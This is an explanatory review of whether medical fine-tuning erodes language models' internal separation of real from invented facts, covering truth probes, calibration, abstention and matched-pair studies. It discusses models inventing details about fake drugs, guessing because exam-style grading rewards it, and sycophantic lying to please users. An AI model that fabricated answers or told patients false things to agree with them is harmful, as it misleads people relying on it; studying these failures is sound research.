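# Does domain fine-tuning erode a language model's internal separation of fact from fiction?

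## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Domain fine-tuning is the further training of a general language model on text or questions from one specialist field. It has become routine in medicine. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that a medical version typically follows the release of a stronger general model. Developers hope fine-tuning will improve answers to specialist questions. The worry is that it might also damage the model's ability to separate fact from falsehood and invention, or its readiness to answer "I don't know".

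A general language model can be fine-tuned for medicine by training it further on medical questions and their answers. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested general and medically fine-tuned models with the question "What is dimicillin?" They invented this drug name by joining a meaningless stem, "dimi-", to the real ending "-cillin", which marks a class of antibiotics. The models had four answers to choose from: the definition that the ending suggests, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with about seven billion parameters, and Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, which other developers made from it by medical fine-tuning. The general model is the parent, the medical one is the specialist, and together they form a matched pair.

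Suppose, purely for illustration, that the parent picks "non-existent drug" and the specialist picks the antibiotic. Something has gone wrong, but the answer alone does not tell us what. There are at least four possibilities:

1. The specialist no longer encodes the difference between real and invented. Inside the parent, "ampicillin" and "dimicillin" produced patterns of numbers from which an observer could tell which drug was real. Inside the specialist they don't.
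2. The specialist still encodes the difference but does not express it. The telltale pattern is there, and the answer comes out as if it were not.
3. The specialist's confidence no longer tracks its accuracy. It puts 97% on "antibiotic", and 97% on plenty of other answers that are also wrong.
4. The specialist has stopped abstaining. Given an open question and no list of options, the parent would have replied that it could not identify the drug. The specialist supplies a dosage.

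These overlap, since a model that stops abstaining may also be failing to express something it encodes. They can also change independently. For example, a model might attach low, accurate confidence to each guess but still guess every time, so that it stays well calibrated but never abstains. *Inside-Out* (2025) formalizes the distinction between encoding and expression. It measures a model's factual knowledge from both its internals and its outputs, and defines hidden knowledge as the amount by which the internal measure exceeds the external one. The distinction probably matters for repair too. A monitor could read the encoding only if it survives, in which case retraining how the model answers might be enough to repair it.

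### What training changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. Post-training then makes it answer questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order as training on example instructions and responses, then optimisation on human feedback, and more recently optimisation on tasks whose answers a program can check. Domain fine-tuning can begin from the base model or from the finished assistant.

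A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) study in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, has 36 layers, each producing 2,560 numbers per token. The activations depend on the input and on the model's weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so changes the activations that a given sentence produces.

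Domain fine-tuning comes in two main forms. Continued pretraining trains the model further to predict the next word, using raw specialist text. BioMistral-7B, for instance, is a general model from the company Mistral that was trained further on research articles from the PubMed archive. Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions paired with the answers the model should give. The two forms differ greatly in how much text they use. In the programming and mathematics experiments in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), continued pretraining ran to 20 billion tokens, while the question-and-answer sets held about 73 million and 103 million.

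The two methods also teach the model different things. Continued pretraining trains it to reproduce everything in the articles, including their confident tone. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a way of responding, and if every question in the set comes with an answer, the set contains no examples of declining to answer. Many medical models are trained with both methods, and researchers use the terms loosely. Jeong and colleagues, for example, call both "domain-adaptive pretraining".

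Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a separate choice, about which weights to change, and a developer can combine it with either form. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the parent's behaviour. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, the two small matrices hold 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million in W₀, or 0.8%. Subtracting BA gives the parent back. A small count of trained numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, though, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes structural differences between the weight changes that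 the two methods make. A result obtained with one may not carry over to the other.

### Truth probes and AUROC

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits the classifier on some of the statements and tests it on the rest. Most truth probes are linear, meaning they compute a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights define a line through activation space, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. This is called the truth direction, and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gave an early account of it.

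The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a high score shows the information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model's later computation uses it. The probe may also have memorised its training set. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check for this called the control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising. A probe that does well on a control task has too much freedom for its other scores to mean much.

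The labels come from people. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no basis for encoding it as false, so a probe that misses it may not have missed anything in the model. Their probe has three outputs: true, false and neither. A two-way probe would have to classify a claim about dimicillin as true or false. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, interpret the three outputs as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. These terms are convenient, but they refer to a classifier's output.

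Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a true statement) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

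### Calibration

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its answer or the confidence it states in its output, such as "90% sure". These can differ. Either measure is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of correct answers matches that level, so that answers given at confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted from earlier work. It sorts answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) writes it as

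ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the number of answers overall, and acc and conf are the bin's share of right answers and its average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.95 and 48 answers are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.65 and 24 answers are right, so its accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the gaps are weighted because bins hold different numbers of answers. Without the weights, a nearly empty bin would count as much as a full one. The largest gap (0.15 here) may be more useful than the ECE when a single badly overconfident region could hurt someone.

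A model can have a better ECE than another model but a worse AUROC. The model above got 72 answers right in all. Suppose a second model also gets 72 right but assigns a confidence of 0.72 to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The first model has a worse ECE but a better AUROC, about 0.62. Fine-tuning could therefore worsen one measure without worsening the other, and a paper that reports only one has not tested for both kinds of damage.

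### Abstention and refusal

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question cannot be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues count as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. In one of their examples, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Without the weight, the question cannot be answered, however much pharmacology the model knows. The dimicillin question poses a different problem because it lies outside the model's knowledge boundary, which separates the questions it can answer from those it cannot.

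Refusal here means declining a request because it is harmful. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts refusal for potential harm as a form of abstention, and Itai and colleagues treat ambiguity, missing knowledge and conflict with human values as three causes of one behaviour. But a model could become more willing to discuss lethal doses without becoming less willing to admit ignorance, so a figure that combines harm-based refusals with admissions of ignorance has to be separated into the two before it can help answer the question.

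Measuring abstention takes two numbers. The abstention rate, also called recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. The second number is needed because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a perfect abstention rate of 1.0 without answering any of the answerable questions.

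Results also depend on the scoring rule. *HalluLens* (2025) is a benchmark for hallucination (fluent answers that are false or unsupported). One of its sample replies gives general information about a non-existent tablet and advises seeing a doctor, and the benchmark scores this as treating the tablet as real. A more lenient judge might have counted the reply as cautious.

Training on exam questions may make a model less likely to abstain. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations grade models this way. This arithmetic is a reason to test whether specialist models abstain less, but it doesn't show that they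 do.

### False, fictional and unfamiliar statements

Studies of "truth" in language models use several kinds of untrue statements, and results for one kind may not hold for another. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statements that are false about the real world from fictional statements, which come from well-known stories, and synthetic statements, which contain names the researchers generated so that models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Fictional and synthetic statements are "neither-valued", meaning neither true nor false about the real world. A fictional statement is neither-valued even if it is correct within its story.

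| Kind of statement | Example | Status in the real world | Likely in training text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, well known | The city of Surat is located in India | True | Yes, often |
| True, obscure | PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors | True | Perhaps rarely |
| False | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic | False | The city, yes; the claim, hardly |
| Fictional | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean | Neither | Yes |
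| Synthetic | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia | Neither | No |

Whether a term is unfamiliar to a model depends on the model's training, not on whether the term names something real. An obscure drug can be both unfamiliar and real, which is why the benchmark *PhantomBench* (2026) treats rare concepts and non-existent ones as separate cases. This especially complicates studies of domain fine-tuning, because medical training makes obscure drugs familiar. If a medically fine-tuned model accepts more strange names than its parent, the reason may be that it has learned that many strange names are real. Dimicillin combines an unfamiliar stem with a very familiar ending. To separate the effects of the two parts, Mo and colleagues also tested words such as "dimiglimto", which has the same stem but a meaningless ending.

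### What each kind of evidence can show

Probes measure what a model encodes, which may differ from what it tells a user. Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning can show whether a signal weakened, moved or stayed the same. A probe fitted on the parent model may fail on the fine-tuned model only because the truth direction has rotated, so researchers should fit a new probe before concluding that the signal is lost. Controlled training experiments, in which researchers choose the training data, provide the best evidence of cause, but they usually rely on artificial data. Behavioural tests measure calibration and abstention directly, but a wrong answer could mean either that the model no longer encodes the truth or that it encodes the truth without expressing it. Case reports from hospitals and laboratories show which failures occur in real use, but they rarely include a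 parent model for comparison.

A matched pair, meaning a fine-tuned model and the exact model it was built from, is nearly essential for any claim that fine-tuning did the damage. Jeong and colleagues complain that developers often compare medical models with models of other sizes and designs, such as Clinical-Camel-70B with GPT-4. A gap between those two could have many causes besides fine-tuning. They instead compare ten medical language models with their original models, choose the best prompt for each model separately, and test whether the differences exceed chance.

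Identifying a fine-tuned model's parent takes some care. OpenBioLLM-8B's developers started from the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, so anyone who compares their model with the assistant version also measures the effect of Meta's post-training. The developers have not disclosed their training data, so a comparison with the base version can show that something in the extra training made a difference, but not what it was.

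## Probing studies: how models encode fact, falsehood and fiction

Researchers need a probe that detects truth, rather than a property that usually accompanies it, before they can test whether domain fine-tuning damages a model's encoding of truth. Most research on truth probes addresses this problem, and most of it uses general-purpose models. Two of the studies below also include medically tuned models, but neither was designed to compare them with the models they were tuned from.

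### Building a difference-of-means probe

*The Geometry of Truth*, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, describes one of the simplest truth probes. Marks and Tegmark worked with Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

1. Write short statements whose truth nobody disputes. One of their sets fills the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries.
2. Decide where in the model to read. Marks and Tegmark took two prompts that differed in one word, so that one ended by placing Toronto in Canada and the other by placing Chicago there. They copied activations from the true run into the false run, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Activations above the statement's last word and its full stop had a large effect, so they read there.
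3. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The result, θ, is the truth direction.
4. Score a new statement. Subtract the overall average from its activations, multiply the result by θ number by number, and add up. A positive score means "true". A logistic function can then squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Test the probe on the fifth of the statements that played no part in the averages, and then on statements about other subjects.

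Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (0, 1), then θ is the difference, (3, 1). With equal numbers of true and false statements, the overall average is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting this from a new statement's activation of (2.5, 0.5) gives (1, −1). The statement's score is then 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, which the logistic function converts to 0.88, so the probe labels it true.

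The 0.88 is not a probability. If every activation were twice as large, the same statement would score 8 and the output would rise to 0.9997, but every statement would stay on the same side of the line.

The usual alternative is logistic regression, which searches for the boundary that best separates the training statements. Marks and Tegmark note that this boundary can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from another feature. In the larger models, both methods classified statements about equally well, but their directions had different effects when added to the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the answer it gave for true statements, where 0 means no effect and 1 means all the way. In the 13-billion-parameter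 model, with probes trained on city statements and their negations, the difference-of-means direction reached 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33. This suggests that the model's computation depends on something along the difference-of-means direction, at least when the task is to label a simple statement.

### Negation and other shortcuts

A probe trained only on city statements might detect how closely two names are associated rather than whether the statement is true. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and Beijing is in China. Negated statements can distinguish association from truth, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though its two names are closely associated. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already found that an earlier truth probe failed on statements containing "not".

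Marks and Tegmark found signs of the same problem in their own data. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the largest model assigned it was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for plain and negated city statements in early layers, then roughly perpendicular, and aligned only in later layers. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter one.

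To fix this, they trained the probes on statements together with their opposites, which improved accuracy on other subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons then classified more than 95% of Spanish translations correctly. City names or sentence templates can't easily explain that result.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text with no facts in it, where the last word was either very likely or rather unlikely. These probes did worse than chance on sets where the probable statement tends to be false, so a truth probe must be detecting more than plausibility. Still, the plausibility direction was surprisingly effective at changing the 13-billion-parameter model's answers (0.70 on the scale above), and they could not explain why. They also concede that uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". In medicine, if a recent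 trial discredited a treatment that textbooks had recommended for decades, the claim that it works would be false but widely accepted in the training text.

### A third answer for invented things

A two-way probe has no category for statements that are neither true nor false, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad addressed this by adding conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to decide which labels are plausible for a new statement. They set the margin wide enough for the plausible labels to include the right one at least 90% of the time. If exactly one of "true" and "false" was plausible, the probe gave that label. Otherwise the statement counted as "neither".

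On Llama-3-8B, the difference-of-means probe confidently labelled most statements about invented cities as true or false. A probe that tracked truth should have classified invented statements as neither.

Across 16 models of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, the difference-of-means probe had Matthews correlation coefficients between 0.48 and 0.60 on medical statements. The coefficient is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

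Their own probe combines three classifiers, one each for statements that are true, false, and neither, and each separates its category from the other two. It also reads every token instead of only the last. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is neither true nor false before the word "Latvia", so the training procedure is designed to find the few tokens that carry the signal. This probe averaged 0.79 on medical statements. It also generalized better to other subjects. After training on medical statements, it averaged about 0.76 on cities and word definitions, compared with 0.21 for the difference-of-means probe.

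Most of the improvement on medical statements seems to come from the third class, since a simpler three-way classifier that read only the last token did no worse, scoring between 0.74 and 0.85. Reading every token helps when nobody has marked where a claim ends, as in a free-text answer. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the probes over all the tokens of Llama-3-8B's medical statements, the difference-of-means probe fell from 0.54 to 0.09 and the simpler three-way classifier from 0.84 to 0.48, while their own probe's score stayed about the same.

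They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. Fine-tuning might therefore weaken the signal for falsehood without weakening the signal for truth, and a study that measured this damage with a single-axis probe would not separate the two signals.

There are two reasons for caution about the third class. First, the three-way probes saw invented statements during training and the two-way probes did not, so the comparison favours the three-way probes. Second, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad dropped real drugs whose names never occur in a large collection of everyday text, and they generated the invented names so that no model would have seen them in training. The real drugs in the data are therefore fairly familiar, while the invented ones are unfamiliar. The "neither" signal may indicate that the model has no information about a name, which would be useful but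 is different from indicating that the name refers to nothing real. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests with more natural examples.

### How easily the verdicts move

A probe that classifies statements correctly under one set of assumptions may classify them differently under another. Dies and colleagues developed P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth) to measure this and applied it to 21 open models of about 3 to 73 billion parameters. They used true, false, fictional and synthetic statements about city locations, medical indications and word definitions. They treated some statements that are neither true nor false as true, then checked whether this changed how ordinary true statements were classified.

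Let B₀ be the set of true test statements that receive the verdict "true" at the start, and B the set that receives it after the change. A retraction is a statement in B₀ that is missing from B. The retraction rate is

ρ = (number of retractions) / (number of statements in B₀).

If a model accepts 80 true statements at first and 20 of those lose their "true" verdict, the rate is 20/80 = 0.25.

Dies and colleagues did this in two ways. They relabelled the chosen statements as true in the training data and refitted the three-way probe on the same activations. For prompted answers, they placed 100 of the chosen statements before a question asking whether a test statement was true, false or neither.

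Retraction rates were much higher for the prompted answers than for the probe. For cities, the median rate for prompted answers was 0.51 or 0.53 with synthetic statements, depending on how the researchers had generated the names, and 0.27 with fictional ones. For word definitions, it was 0.49 or 0.67 with synthetic statements and 0.34 with fictional ones. The probe's rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical indications and 0.08 for word definitions.

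The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that models' internal beliefs are more stable than their answers, because its two versions apply different kinds of pressure. Relabelling changes the classifier's training data but leaves the model alone, while adding a hundred strange sentences to the prompt changes what the model is processing. The probe was never applied to activations produced with those sentences in the prompt, and those activations might have changed as much as the answers did.

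The counts for medical statements also make the probe's stability look less impressive. Over the 21 models, the probe accepted 12,679 true medical statements at baseline. It stopped accepting 384 of them (3.0%) when synthetic drug statements were treated as true, 237 (1.9%) when fictional statements were, and 389 (3.1%) when random numbers were. Random numbers have no meaning, so much of this small movement probably comes from refitting the classifier.

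The retraction rate also counts only statements that the probe stops accepting as true, so it can't show that the probe became more likely to accept statements as true. At baseline, the probe had missed 1,622 true medical statements. It accepted 844 of these (52%) after the synthetic statements were counted as true.

The type of probe also matters. When Dies and colleagues repeated the work with a difference-of-means probe, random numbers caused it to stop accepting 54% of the true medical statements it had previously accepted. They attribute this to the probe's reliance on averages, which extra points can shift. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that "barely moves" describes one probe and not truth probes in general.

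In 12 of the 21 models, the retracted statements included some about treatments that are nearly right or need a qualifier, such as morphine for colic. In seven, they included statements about experimental drugs known only by codes such as XL999. A specialist model ought to improve on both kinds of statement.

### The medically tuned models in these studies

Both model lists include Llama3-Med42-8B, from M42 Health, and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, from Contact Doctor. Dies and colleagues do not discuss these two models individually, but the detailed results of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allow a comparison with two general models of the same size, the base model Llama-3-8B and the assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do not identify either general model as a parent of the medical models, so the models compared are closely related but not matched pairs.

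| Model | Three-way probe on medical statements | Same kind of probe, trained on cities, tested on medical statements | Answers "true" to true medical statements | Answers "true" to false ones | Answers "true" to invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (general, base) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 33% | 8% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general, assistant) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 54% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 69% | 13% | 17% |
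| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B (medical) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 79% | 32% | 27% |

The first two columns of figures are Matthews coefficients for probes, and the other three cover the models' own answers to a multiple-choice prompt. When the probe is trained and tested on medical statements, the four models score almost the same, whereas the medical models should have scored clearly lower if medical tuning had erased the difference between real and invented drugs.

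Transfer between subjects is less uniform. Bio-Medical-Llama scores below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in all six pairings of a training subject with a different test subject, while Med42 scores higher in three and lower in three. Bio-Medical-Llama's lower scores could mean that training on medical text made its truth directions for different subjects less alike, but weaker assistant training would explain them equally well. Across all 16 models, assistants transfer better than base models (0.77 against 0.68 on average), and Bio-Medical-Llama's transfer scores resemble those of base Llama-3-8B.

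The prompted answers differ much more. Bio-Medical-Llama answered "true" to 27% of the statements about invented drugs, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also answered "true" more often to both true and false statements, so it seems more inclined to agree in general, rather than specifically worse at telling real from invented. About half of the statements about invented drugs are negated, so answering "true" does not always mean endorsing a made-up treatment. Med42 did much better on true statements and only slightly worse on the others.

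The four models almost never answered "neither" for invented drugs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so 1% of the time and the others about 0%. Because the general models were already near zero, this prompt could not have revealed a loss of abstention. Larger general models did use the answer; Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose it for 54% of the same statements.

For all four models, the probe therefore scores much higher than the model's prompted answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe scores 0.83 and the prompted answers 0.37. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since the probe was trained on 3,849 labelled medical statements and the prompt included none. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that small changes in the prompt's wording could shift the scores noticeably.

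Dies and colleagues also measured the average probability that each model gives to the tokens of the disease name in a statement. For invented diseases, it was 0.039 in Med42 and 0.041 in Bio-Medical-Llama, compared with 0.031 in both general models. For true statements, it was about 0.40 in the medical models, compared with 0.38 and 0.37 in the general ones. Medical tuning may have made medical-sounding words more probable overall, which fits the lean towards agreement, but this evidence is weak because the differences are small and the models are not matched pairs.

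### Truth in a story and falsehood told to please

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examines how probes handle fictional statements. It proposes that a model contains a range of truth directions, from those that work for almost any kind of statement to those that work only within one domain.

They found that a probe trained on real-world truth also classifies statements that are true within a story as true. A truth probe therefore doesn't detect fiction by itself. It may separate the right location of Bikini Bottom from a wrong one without indicating that the place doesn't exist. This finding is compatible with the results of Dies and colleagues, whose baseline probe was trained on examples that labelled fiction as "not true". Whether a probe separates fact from fiction depends heavily on whether its training labels distinguished the two.

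In medicine, the equivalent of a story is any text that sets its own facts, such as an invented case history in an exam question. "The patient has a fever" can be true within the case even though no such patient exists. When a probe classifies a specialist model's answer as true, it may be detecting that the answer agrees with the case in the prompt. A monitor for invented facts would therefore need examples of them in its training set.

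Ying and colleagues also compared base models with chat models and found that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying, where a model states a falsehood to agree with the user, further from those of other types of truth. A probe fitted on plain facts may therefore be poor at detecting when a chat model falsely tells a patient what they hope to hear. The result also shows that further training can change how kinds of truth relate to one another without removing any of them. Post-training differs from domain fine-tuning, though, so measurements before and after domain fine-tuning are needed to determine whether truth directions survive it.

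### Probes on medical questions

The statements in these experiments are short and follow templates, unlike real medical questions. In September 2026 Mishra and colleagues reported how well probes carry over between sets of medical questions. Changing the medical specialty lowered AUROC by about 0.03, changing the writing style lowered it by about 0.10, and changing the corpus lowered it by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in another.

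Changing the subject matter therefore reduced performance the least. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 (an invented starting point) would fall to 0.82 after a change of specialty and to 0.64 after the worst change of corpus. Much of what such a probe learns apparently concerns how a text is written. A hospital that fits a probe on exam questions and then runs it on clinicians' notes changes both style and corpus.

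This also complicates studies of fine-tuning, because specialist models write differently from the models they were fine-tuned from. If a probe scores each model's own answers and the specialist scores lower, the change in style could explain a loss as large as the one Mishra and colleagues measured. Giving both models identical statements to read avoids this particular problem.

Mishra and colleagues also found that the raw scores of probes were poorly calibrated. One reason is that the output depends on the scale of the activations as well as on which side of the line a statement falls, as the two-number example above shows. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that a score of 0.5 might mean the model has no information either way, or the probe cannot detect it. A hospital that wanted to withhold answers below "90% true" would first have to calibrate the scores using labelled examples from its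 own setting, and probably again after each round of fine-tuning.

Reading a signal is also easier than using it to change behaviour. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found that medical hallucination can be detected from a model's neurons, the individual units within its layers, but not controlled through them. The interventions in *The Geometry of Truth* did change answers, but they shifted a whole direction in activation space, and the model had only to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE" for a simple statement. A hallucinated medical answer results from many steps, and the neurons that reveal it need not be the ones that cause it. For a specialist model, a readable signal could help flag likely hallucinations, but it would not by itself provide a way to correct them.

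### What a probe can establish about belief

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set five conditions for trusting a truth probe. It should work on new statements of the same kind and on statements about other subjects. It should not classify a statement as true or false when it is neither. Shifting activations along the probe's direction should change the model's output, and the shift should affect words relevant to the statement's truth more than unrelated words.

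They tested the last two conditions by shifting activations just before the final part of a statement, such as "Latvia", and comparing how much this affected the correct word and a random word of the same length. On a standardised scale, the difference was 0.44 for their probe's "true" direction and 0.16 for the difference-of-means direction.

A probe that meets all five conditions supports the fairly modest claim that the model carries a signal that tracks the truth of short, simple statements and influences how the model completes them. Calling this signal a belief is defensible as shorthand. But such a probe does not show that the model uses the signal when it writes three paragraphs about a drug, and the result on medical hallucination is a reason to doubt that it always does.

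A negative result is even weaker evidence, because these probes are linear and each reads only one layer. A model could encode the difference between real and invented drugs in a form they miss.

None of these studies settles whether "neither" means unreal or merely unfamiliar. A test could distinguish the two by comparing invented drugs with real ones that are just as rare in the training text, measuring that rarity separately for the parent and specialist models.

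## Before-and-after comparisons of a model's internals

Three studies from 2025 compared models' internals before and after further training, and all three found that much of the internal structure survived. But none of them ran a truth probe on both a medical model and the model it was fine-tuned from. One studied general post-training, another studied medical models without probing for truth, and the third probed for a different distinction in a model fine-tuned on general-knowledge questions.

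### What general post-training leaves in place

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the Instruct version, which went through all of Meta's post-training. They repeated most of the work on Mistral-7B. None of these models is medical, and the results may not carry over to medical fine-tuning, because it is also meant to add facts, while general post-training mostly teaches a model how to respond.

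They first used the patching technique from *The Geometry of Truth*. They copied the model's activations on a true statement into its run on a matching false one, then recorded log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)] for its answer. Repeating this for every layer and token position maps where the model processes the fact.

Across seven sets of statements, the base model's map correlated with those of the two post-trained versions at between 0.979 and 0.998. For the set containing facts taken from the fine-tuning data, the correlations were about 0.997. These figures slightly overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, and two maps that are mostly zeros correlate strongly if their few high values coincide. At individual positions, the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

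Du and colleagues patched activations between base and post-trained models. Inserting the base model's activations into a post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and develops new ones alongside them.

Du and colleagues also found that the truth direction, computed as a difference of means, was very similar in the base and Instruct models. They then trained probes on five subjects and tested them on a sixth. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the Instruct model classified that model's activations with 94.7% accuracy, and a probe trained on the base model classified the same activations with 95.9% accuracy. Across the six subjects, the base model's probe was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the Instruct model's. Adding the base model's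 direction to the Instruct model's activations also flipped its answers about as well as adding the Instruct model's own direction did.

The experimental set-up makes this less impressive. Du and colleagues included four worked examples in each prompt, asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE", and read the activations at the prompt's last token, just before the answer. The direction may therefore partly encode which of those two words the model is about to produce. The model can produce both words before and after post-training, so that part of the direction would survive whatever happened to the model's factual knowledge.

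The direction for refusing harmful requests behaved differently. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. Adding the Instruct model's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. The difference was smaller in the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which refused 85% of harmless requests when Du and colleagues added the base model's direction.

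This contrast makes sense if pretraining produces the truth direction and post-training produces most of the refusal behaviour. Du and colleagues did not test abstention, but developers also teach it largely in post-training, so it may be more fragile than the truth direction. A specialist model could therefore keep the truth direction of the model it was fine-tuned from but no longer say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

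They also looked for what causes changes in confidence. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, make the output probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token ranks first. Largely the same neurons did this before and after post-training, so these neurons cannot explain why post-trained models differ in confidence, and the cause remains unknown. Even if the truth direction stays stable, calibration may still change.

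Nor does stability for plain facts extend to sycophantic lying, as the results of Ying and colleagues showed.

### Medical models and tuning vectors

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) examines three medical models: Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha, Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B and MediPhi. The two Aloe models started from base models, so comparing them with their parents also measures the effect of learning to follow instructions. MediPhi started from Phi-3.5-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, so of the three comparisons it best isolates the effect of medical fine-tuning.

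Tanwar and colleagues ran each model on 100 million tokens of biomedical articles and recorded which feed-forward neurons were active (activation above zero). They wrote each layer's neurons as a string of ones and zeros and counted the edits needed to turn the parent's string into the specialist's. The number of edits was small in all three families, but it rose sharply in the last layers of the Llama models.

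Edit distance is a lenient measure here because it allows insertions and deletions. The strings 010101 and 101010 differ at every position, but their edit distance is only 2, since deleting the first 0 of 010101 and adding a 0 at the end produces 101010. Position matters for neurons, so counting the positions that differ would have been a stricter test.

The weights barely changed either. The cosine similarity between the parent's weights and the specialist's, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, was 0.9975 for the Llama model and 0.9998 for the other two. In the Llama family, patching experiments with factual prompts also highlighted similar regions in the base, Instruct and medical versions.

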